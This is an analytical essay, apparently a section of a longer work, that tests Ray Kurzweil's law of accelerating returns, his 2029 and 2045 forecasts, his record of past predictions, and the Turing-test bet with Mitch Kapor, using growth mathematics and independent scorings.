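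Competition between people is a better reason to expect pressure to merge. If implants made some workers much more capable, others might feel forced to get them, even if everyone would have preferred that nobody did. Torres doubts that most people would have the choice, and predicts that the "tech oligarchs" will reserve uploading for themselves. That prediction is a guess about motives. Musk and the founders of Merge Labs state the opposite aim, and Musk says he wants to stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence.

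Cost is a stronger reason for concern. Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound and proteins that make neural activity easier to detect. Core Memory estimates that the gene therapy needed to deliver such proteins to an adult brain would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and possibly far more. Prices may fall, as they did for phones, but users would still depend on whoever owned the computers that did part of their thinking.

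Musk told Wait But Why in 2017 that people without disabilities would be able to use brain-computer interfaces in about 8 to 10 years, or between 2025 and 2027. At the start of 2026, companies were still testing their implants on patients. Merge Labs began that year with $252 million, but Blania said its work would "probably take many years". Most of the technology it needs does not yet exist in a form that doctors could use. Even on Kurzweil's schedule, human-level AI comes before the connection to the neocortex, so people would first have to live alongside such AI without the link that is supposed to protect them.

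One reply is that AI could speed up the research, and OpenAI expects it to do so at Merge Labs. Another is that AI might take years to go from human level to overwhelming superiority, leaving time to finish the link. A third is that people could slow AI down while they wait. Bashkansky allows for this, but it is hard to reconcile with the first premise. Altman wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped", and Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which also favours merging people with machines, argues that limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. If governments could still hold AI back for the decade or more that the link may need, people would already have a way to control it without an implant.

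## The law of accelerating returns, premise by premise

Kurzweil derives his dates for human-level AI and for merger from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps engineers build the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he presented this as a general law of evolution, with computers as the latest case. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that he treats the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. His argument has five premises and a conclusion.

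1. The computing power that a fixed sum buys, known as price-performance, grows exponentially.
2. This growth outlasts any one technology, because a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limits.
3. Researchers can estimate the computing power of the human brain, and machines will match it.
4. The software for human-level thinking will follow the hardware.
5. Medicine, brain scanning and nanotechnology are becoming information technologies, so they will improve in the same way.
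6. People will therefore merge with machines by 2045.

Human-level AI needs only the first four premises, but merger also needs premise 5.

### The mathematics of growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at P₀ and its doubling time is T, then after a time t it has reached

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T).

A millionfold gain takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says price-performance doubles "about every sixteen months", so 20 doublings would take just under 27 years, compared with 40 years if each took 24 months. This rate matches another figure in the book: a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months.

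Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

Here L is the limit, k sets the speed and m is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, when the quantity has reached half its limit, and then slows down.

Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, becomes infinite at a definite date. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives the example dW/dt = W², in which doubling knowledge W quadruples the speed at which it grows. The solution is W = 1/(D − t), which becomes infinite at date D. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but Kurzweil rejects it because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy.

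He prefers a curve between the two. In his model, computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, because better computers are better design tools. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = cW, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, which produces a "double exponential", W = A exp(b e^(gt)), where A, b and g are constants. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, though it never reaches zero. (The 2001 essay contains a slip at this point, since its formula makes the exponent grow only with the square of time.)

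The predicted form of growth depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. In the more general rule dW/dt = cW^a, growth is exponential only if a is exactly 1. It is hyperbolic if a is larger and slower than exponential if a is smaller, as it would be if new ideas became harder to find as knowledge accumulated. With a = ½, for example, knowledge eventually grows as the square of time.

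### The price of computing

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of computing power per $1,000, after inflation, for 49 machines, starting with the calculators used in the 1890 American census. By his reckoning, the doubling time of price-performance was three years from 1910 to 1950, fell to two years for the period up to 1966, and had reached one year by 2001. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he added that the first $1,000 computer that could execute a million instructions per second took 90 years to achieve, and that manufacturers were by then adding another million every day.

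The doubling time has since stopped shrinking, although Kurzweil's early dates relied on it getting ever shorter. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2023, but his later figure is 16 months. Price-performance grew 11,200-fold between 2005 and 2023, but it would have grown about 260,000-fold if it had doubled every year. In 2001 he stressed that the trend line curved upwards on a logarithmic graph. In 2024 he told Science Friday that it is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which describes an ordinary exponential.

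Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, found even slower improvement. It estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by about 30% a year, doubling every 32 months. Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as a calculation. Kurzweil charts the best price-performance at each date, and the latest machines on his chart are Nvidia's AI chips, which gain much of their speed by working with less precise numbers. Epoch AI found that such chips run roughly ten times faster with 16-bit numbers than with ordinary 32-bit ones. AI benefits from this speedup because it tolerates rough arithmetic, but designers cannot repeat the gain many times because each number has a limited number of bits to remove.

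The choice of doubling time makes a difference of decades.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for a millionfold gain | Time for a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Kurzweil, 2005 | 20 years | 30 years |
| 16 months | Kurzweil, 2024 | 27 years | 40 years |
| 24 months | Illustration | 40 years | 60 years |
| 32 months | Epoch AI, 2024 | 53 years | 80 years |

The growth has also become harder to sustain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Kurzweil can accept this finding, because his law has always allowed for growing resources. But it undermines his explanation, because better tools alone have not kept chips improving. The industry has also had to hire ever more researchers, and for the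 trend to continue, it must keep hiring them or find machines that can do their work.

Kurzweil often describes the present as the point where the curve turns sharply upwards. In 2001 he wrote of the "knee of the curve" and thought the trends behind productivity were just entering their explosive phase. In 2024 he wrote that the world had entered "the sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential curve has no knee. Any two stretches of equal length have the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled, so where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes.

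Kurzweil reasonably points out that hardly anyone paid attention when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers in the 1980s, but everyone noticed when it grew from 20 million to 80 million a decade later. A steady trend can cross a threshold that matters to society, but the curve does not show where that threshold lies, so a forecaster needs separate evidence for it.

### One technology after another

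Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to continue the exponential trend in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each followed an S-curve, and engineers moved to the next as the old one approached its limit, so the successive S-curves added up to an exponential. He proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, as the sixth. He estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as a human brain.

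Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies technological forecasting, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. He considers an apparent exponential to be the early part of an S-curve, and expects growth across the whole series of technologies to level off just as it did for each one. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil calls this kind of objection "the criticism from Malthus", after the economist who expected population to outrun food. He replies that rabbits in a new habitat stop multiplying when they run out of food and space, whereas technology builds on its own earlier results and on human ingenuity. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but thinks computing will not come near it this century.

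Both men therefore expect a limit but disagree about when it will matter. Past data cannot show who is right, because early in an S-curve many different limits fit the same points almost equally well. Kurzweil has the better record so far, since price-performance kept growing after 2019, although specialized AI chips rather than nanotubes sustained it. Still, he has only four earlier shifts from one technology to the next as evidence, and the next technology may not be ready when the present one reaches its limit.

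Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, defends his forecasts by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. Similarly, he thinks the overall trend in technology is predictable even though the fate of a single company is not. Kurzweil (2006) offered to name the cost of sequencing a unit of DNA in 2012 and said the figure was likely to be correct. The comparison gives technology forecasts too much credit, because the history of computing has happened only once, whereas physicists can repeat an experiment on a gas as often as they like and have a theory of why it behaves as it does.

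Kurzweil also chose which trends to plot. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that he cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that don't follow his law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Mitch Kapor, Kurzweil's opponent in the bet on the Turing test, similarly told O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, that Kurzweil was "very good at having a lot of curves that point up to the right". Kurzweil can answer that he claims precise trends only for information technologies. That defends his forecasts about computers, but he then has to show that the technology for merging with them is also an information technology.

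### The milestone chart

Kurzweil argues from the history of life that acceleration is older than computers. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, while later changes took tens of millions of years and then hundreds of thousands. Among humans, a major change in technology took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

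In the 2005 book he plotted such milestones on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered with a version that uses 15 lists of milestones, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These milestones also fall near a straight line.

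The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a more damaging objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). Because the horizontal axis measures time before the present, the line will point to the present whenever anyone draws it. Suppose a historian lists events so that each is half as old as the one before. The gap after each event is then half that event's age, and the gaps shrink to nothing at the moment of writing. A historian who did the same in 1800 would have found the singularity due in 1800. Using 15 lists does not remove this effect, because their compilers all lived at about the same time and knew more about the recent past. Modis, who gathered the lists, thought the data fitted an S-curve that was already about halfway up.

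The chart is therefore very weak evidence for any date. The computing data are much better, because the machines were built in known years and engineers could measure their speed.

### The computing power of a brain

Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain's computing capacity multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that does the same job as each brain region, and 10¹⁹ for one that copies the important details of every neuron and connection. Lloyd Watts's computer model of part of the hearing system was one reason to think the smaller number might be enough. Kurzweil reported that efficient simulations of this kind need about a thousand times less computation than the neurons could in theory perform.

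He has since lowered the figure. His 2024 book uses 10¹⁴, and in the Science Friday interview he said that about a trillion (10¹²) calculations per second would match what people can do. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of ten million.

He met his timetable for brain-level computing only because of this change. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. The latest figure he gave Science Friday was 135 billion per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is about 150 times less but still enough to match a brain under the new estimate of 10¹⁴. A lower estimate may well be right, since AI systems can now do many things that people do.

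Kurzweil argues that even a large error would matter little on an exponential curve. In 2001 he calculated that underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand would delay his dates by about 9 years, by a factor of a million 17 years, and by a factor of a billion 24 years. Those figures assume that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If it stayed at 16 months, the delays would be 13, 27 and 40 years, so a millionfold error would move his 2045 date into the 2070s.

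### Software and the complexity brake

Kurzweil has always said that a machine with the brain's computing power also needs suitable software to be intelligent. In 2001 and 2005 he expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He also thought the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome holds only about a billion bytes. Leaving out the genome's repetitions, he estimated the brain's initial design at about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time.

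AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which reconstructs Kurzweil's argument, finds that he shows software and brain science advancing quickly but does not compare their speed with that of hardware or measure it in years. The software could therefore arrive long after the machines to run it.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress slows as understanding improves, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of thinking, and that the breakthroughs needed for this do not come at an exponential rate. They also pointed out that the law of accelerating returns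 is not a physical law and that such trends can end.

Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that Allen and Greaves had exaggerated the complexity of the brain, because the brain repeats the same patterns and the genome limits how much separate design the brain can contain. He also denied that software improves slowly. Computers solved one standard planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with faster processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

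Kurzweil's genome argument shows less than he claims, because a genome guides a brain's growth inside a living cell but doesn't fully describe the finished brain. It contains nothing that a person learns later, and Kurzweil wrote that contact with the world makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design. His point about algorithms is stronger, although it is far easier to improve performance on a well-defined planning problem than to improve our understanding of thought.

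AI has mostly progressed as Kurzweil predicted, but by a different method than he expected. In his 2024 book he describes how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that neural networks with a single layer could not solve certain problems, after which most of the funding disappeared. Networks with many layers could solve them but needed far more computing power and data than anyone then had. By 2016 the price-performance of computing had risen by a factor of about 2.8 billion, and networks with a hundred layers had become practical. Researchers avoided the complexity brake by training large networks on examples, without first working out how the brain thinks. The effective models of every brain region that Kurzweil had expected by the mid-2020s did not arrive, but AI advanced without them.

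This success is less helpful for a merger. Developers could train language models on an enormous amount of existing text. Virtual neurons would have to work with the signals of a particular person's cortex, and there is no comparable store of recordings from which to learn those signals.

### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

The 2005 book derives the date of the singularity from the world's total output of computing. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation as follows.

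1. By 2030 the world will spend about $10¹², or a trillion dollars, a year on computing.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so a trillion dollars will buy 10²⁶.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also amount to 10²⁶. The world will then be adding as much computing power each year as all living people have.
4. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, because it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.
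5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, and a year's output will be 10³⁵. That is a billion times the power of all human brains, so he sets the date at 2045.

AI Impacts found no reason why the profound change should come at a factor of a billion rather than in the early 2030s. With a doubling time of 16 months, each tenfold change in that threshold moves the predicted date by more than four years.

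The calculation also depends on hardware improving much faster than it has. Kurzweil's figures for annual output in the early 2030s range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ calculations per second. Reaching 10³⁵ by the mid-2040s would take another 20 to 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five to eight months. The appendix to the same book predicts that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second slightly later, in about 2049. If price-performance instead doubles every 16 months from its 2023 level, $1,000 will not buy that much until about 2076.

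The 2024 book's goal, a millionfold extension of the mind, is easier to meet. If a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, the goal requires 10²⁰. At 16 months per doubling, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2049, and $10,000 would buy it in about 2045. At 24 months per doubling, $1,000 would not buy it until 2062. Considering hardware alone, 2045 is a defensible date for this smaller goal.

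Neither calculation shows when surgeons or nanobots could join that computing power to a living cortex.

### From computing to medicine and nanotechnology

Kurzweil fills this gap by arguing that "everything is ultimately becoming information technology", as he told O'Keefe. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its planned 15 years, researchers had sequenced only 1% of the genome, and critics said they would never finish. But seven annual doublings multiply 1% by 128, and the project ended on schedule. Kurzweil concluded that once scientists could read and edit DNA, medicine would advance as fast as computing. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to reach its peak in the 2010s.

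He predicted the nanobot in much the same way. In 2001 he estimated that engineers were shrinking technology by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a device one millimetre across in 2001 would be about 7 micrometres across by 2030, roughly the size of a red blood cell. He wrote that the main remaining obstacles were size and cost. This reasoning treats a nanobot as a smaller version of an existing machine. But a robot in the bloodstream would also need power, steering and a way to work beside neurons without harming them, and no trend in chip making shows when engineers will solve those problems.

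DNA sequencing kept pace with computing. Kurzweil writes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997% since his 2005 book. That is a 33,000-fold drop, with the cost halving about every 14 months. Developing new drugs, however, became more expensive. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Cheap sequencing gave researchers far more information about the body, but they still had to find out what a drug would do inside it.

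A commenter on the same review that accused Kurzweil of cherry-picking raised Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that describes this problem well. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The total gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. If computing takes up half of a project's time, infinitely fast computers would make it only twice as fast.

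Kurzweil gave Science Friday the example of Moderna, which he said used AI to choose its COVID-19 vaccine in two days. US regulators authorized the vaccine for emergency use about 11 months later, after it had been manufactured and tested in tens of thousands of volunteers. Choosing the vaccine instantly would have shortened the whole process by less than 1%.

Kurzweil expects simulated biology to replace much of this testing. He points out that people had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted some 200 million. Those predictions removed a slow step from many experiments, but the shape of a protein is much simpler than the effect of an implant on a brain over ten years. Regulators could let a simulation replace a trial only if they already had good evidence that it predicts what happens in patients, and gathering that evidence requires trials.

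In 2001 Kurzweil also expected the underlying rate of economic growth to double about every decade. He took 3.5% as the accepted limit for the United States, so two doublings would have brought growth to 14% by 2021. American growth has averaged about 2% a year since 2001. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, examines the reasoning behind such forecasts. Growth accelerates if firms can easily replace labour and other inputs with information, because the fast-improving part of the economy then makes up a growing share of the whole. Otherwise the slow-improving parts limit overall growth, however cheap computing becomes.

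Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in economic data, such as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a shift of investment towards information technology. Most of his tests were negative, and the trends that were consistent with acceleration were too slow to produce a singularity for many decades. His data predate the recent boom in AI, so they cannot rule out an acceleration since then, but they show that several decades of exponential progress in computing had not led to comparable growth in the rest of the economy.

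Merger depends on this step more than on any other. The link to the brain needs hardware that can survive in living tissue, and it also needs trials long enough to reveal slow damage. It must also make far more contact with neurons. The number of neurons that researchers could record at once doubled about every seven years in the half-century to 2011. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 70 years, compared with about 13 years for computing at Kurzweil's rate.

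## Kurzweil's record, and his date for human-level AI

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since the 1980s, and many of the dates have passed. Readers can therefore use his record to judge his predictions for 2029 and 2045 without relying on the law of accelerating returns.

To score a prediction fairly, a grader needs a date, a threshold and a comparison with what other people expected at the time. A prediction with no date can never be proved wrong, and if it has no threshold, two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it came true. The comparison matters because anyone can score well by predicting that things will stay as they are.

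In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, which is easy to check. He was much less precise at the TED conference in February 2005, where he said that computers would "disappear" by 2010 and that devices would write images directly onto the retina. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) cited this as wording that lets him claim to be technically correct. Computers were still visible everywhere in 2010, but Kurzweil could answer that he meant the small processors hidden inside other products.

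### The scores

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded them himself. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The 12 had not come true by the end of 2009, but he expected them to within a year or two and counts them as successes, which gives him 127 out of 147, or 86%. He repeated that figure to Fortune (2017) and, when asked for a prediction he got wrong, named self-driving cars by 2009.

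Kurzweil complained that his critics picked out a few failures and ignored everything else. He wrote that one critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones. The complaint is fair, but someone other than Kurzweil should grade the whole list.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized such a scoring and published it as *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, each working through the list in a different random order. Anything that had come true by 2011 counted as true. Of their 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, graded all but one of the statements and was harsher, with 30%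 true and 57% false. The second group chose which statements to grade, so the first result is more reliable. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the next decade's predictions in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

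Kurzweil does even worse if a prediction counts as correct only when every part of it came true. Under that rule, he was right on 4 of 59 gradable predictions (7%) from Wikipedia's list for the years up to 2019. Other well-known futurists score about as badly, with roughly 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. The rule is severe, because a prediction with four correct details fails if a fifth is wrong. But the few predictions that pass tend to be cautious, such as Kurzweil's forecast that the world economy would not collapse.

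The table puts the scorings side by side. "Right" includes the predictions that graders called weakly true or essentially correct.

| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
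| Strict rule, every part true | Up to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

Armstrong's volunteers judged Kurzweil's predictions 42% accurate at ten years ahead and 24% accurate at twenty. He made his 2029 prediction thirty years ahead and his 2045 one forty years ahead, so this trend counts against both. But the trend probably exaggerates the effect of distance, because many of the failures for 2019 come from a single mistake about virtual reality. All five statements that the volunteers unanimously judged false concerned virtual reality, including artificial touch that was "widely available and fully convincing".

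Armstrong also considered that Kurzweil might foresee the right technologies but expect them too early. He suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is ten years too optimistic, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. The same corrections would move the singularity, which Kurzweil predicted in 2005 for 2045, to 2055 or 2085.

These scores don't measure how well Kurzweil did compared with other people, because nobody collected a matching set of forecasts in 1999. Armstrong strongly suspected that most people would have done a lot worse. The comparison matters because the two statements with the best scores were not equally hard to predict. One was that an underclass would still exist in 2019, which required no insight into technology. The other, which was much harder to foresee in 1999, was that people would use almost unbreakable encryption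 while databases recorded nearly every move they made, with privacy still a major political issue.

### Three disputed predictions

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A critic called this false, but Kurzweil marked it correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves, chips in hearing aids and a range of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He was right if a phone in a pocket counts as embedded in clothing, but a reader in 1999 would probably have imagined a computer built into the garment, especially since the full prediction also mentioned rings and earrings.

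The second dispute is about the word "commonly". Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used in 2009 and that a transition from single-layer chips would be under way. He graded this correct because most image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors had stacked layers. But in the same passage he cited a forecast that chips with connections running vertically through the silicon would make up only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Stacked chips were common in cameras but rare in processors. His larger argument depends on their use in processors, where he expected them to replace flat circuits when those reached their limit.

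He also predicted that by 2009 a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, which was then his estimate of the brain's capacity. IBM's Roadrunner, one of the fastest machines that year, performed a little over one quadrillion. Kurzweil graded the prediction "essentially correct" because IBM was building Sequoia, a machine that would reach 20 quadrillion in 2012, and because he had made his predictions by decade. One critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Both judgements were partly right. The prediction was off by a factor of almost 20 in 2009, but Sequoia did start work in 2012, and three years is a small error for a forecast made in the 1990s. However, Kurzweil decided how much delay to allow only after the date had passed.

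He was much more lenient in other cases. He predicted that many of the flying weapons of 2009 would be the size of small birds or smaller, and graded this "essentially correct" too, although the aircraft he cited as already in service had a wingspan of 4.5 feet and the smaller ones were still in development.

### Better on computers than on bodies

The merger depends on medicine, nanotechnology and brain interfaces, so Kurzweil's record in those fields matters more to the 2045 date than his overall score. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that he tended to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change, but generally forecast software much better. The commenter's examples were speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks, which were hard to predict in 1999 from the methods of the day.

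Kurzweil made other successful predictions about computing. In a book written in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. His forecast of a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 also came true by 2009, at least when measured by the peak speed of a graphics card. Programs seldom reach that peak, but the shortfall is small compared with the thousandfold changes he was forecasting.

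His clearest failure is in medicine. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. American life expectancy at birth rose by less than two years over the following decade. He now expects medicine to reach that pace by the early 2030s, about twenty years later than he first predicted.

Kurzweil also gave himself credit for medical predictions on weak evidence. He had written that by 2009 bioengineered treatments would reduce the toll of cancer, heart disease and other illnesses. He marked this correct because the American death rate from heart disease fell by 19% between 1999 and 2006, and the rate from cancer by 11% between 1999 and 2007. But the rates fell mostly for reasons other than bioengineering. Kurzweil attributed much of the improvement to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only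 some of which he described as early examples of bioengineering.

In the same document he wrote that a gene therapy from United Therapeutics, a company he advised, "has cured pulmonary hypertension", and added that the therapy was still in human trials. A lung transplant is still the only cure for the disease. He also predicted that methods for reprogramming biology would be a million times more powerful for the same cost in 20 years (by 2030). There is no agreed measure of their power, so nobody will be able to grade that prediction.

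In nanotechnology, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous machines, built atom by atom, with onboard computers. He graded this "partially correct". His evidence was that chip makers could produce features about 30 nanometres across and that scientists could place single atoms precisely, but he named no machine of the kind he had predicted.

Most of Kurzweil's ambitious predictions about brain interfaces are for the 2030s, so they can't be checked yet. He predicted that in 2019 retinal and neural implants would exist but have limited use. That was accurate, but surgeons had already put experimental versions of both into patients in the 1990s. The best available guide to his later predictions is his record in medicine and nanotechnology, where progress also depends on living tissue or on machines that nobody has built. He has been far too optimistic in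 both fields.

### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has a clearer test than almost any of his other forecasts. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and each put up $10,000. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, holds the bet. The money will go to Kurzweil's own foundation if he wins, or to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, if Kapor wins.

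The rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are demanding. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a full trial takes 24 hours. The judges then decide which candidates are human and rank all four by how human they seem. The computer passes only if it meets two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
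2. Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition prevents a program from winning merely by being odd in a way that judges forgive. Only a trial arranged by the Long Now Foundation can settle the bet, according to the prediction-market question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, and that a machine without them would give itself away under skilled questioning. Kurzweil argued that researchers would reverse-engineer the brain and build programs that think as it does. Language models have weakened Kapor's argument, because people have written so much about their bodies, emotions and lives that a program can learn to discuss them without having any. The models have also weakened Kurzweil's argument, because developers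 built them without reverse-engineering the brain.

The length of the conversation greatly affects the result of a Turing test. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges in five-minute conversations, and its promoters declared that it had passed the test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil rejected the claim and published a transcript to show how weak the program was. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

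In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much stronger result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. However, five minutes is much shorter than two hours, and the judges were mostly students and paid volunteers with no special skill at exposing a machine.

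Kurzweil has prepared a defence in case he loses the bet. In his film of *The Singularity Is Near*, a program called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would then win the money, but says his view of the future would have been "essentially correct", since his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. This defence is reasonable for human-level AI, because an error of four years in thirty is small. It would be less reasonable to treat a successful AI prediction as evidence that he can time other technologies equally well.

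### What experts expected

Most experts were more doubtful than Kurzweil when he first gave the date. He often recalls a Stanford conference, held after his 1999 book came out, where about 80% of the AI researchers present agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence but thought it would take a hundred years.

A 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which marked fifty years of AI research, provides firmer evidence. Kurzweil reports that the organizers asked attendees when a computer would pass the Turing test, and the most popular answers were 25 years and 50 years. The first would be 2031, close to his own date. Attendees were far more doubtful when asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said it would never happen.

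Forecasts have since moved towards his date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, they gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

By 2025, experts' answers depended heavily on the question. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce human-level AI. The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel of AI experts for regular forecasts. On average, they put the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 at roughly one in four. In that scenario,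 AI outdoes any software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks.

Forecasters who considered the actual bet were much more confident. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%. On a related question, about a long Turing test with well-informed and hostile judges, the median estimate was April 2029. Forecasters on the same site gave AI a 12% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months before 2030. These forecasts are compatible because a program that can sound like a person for two hours may still be unable to run a business for months.

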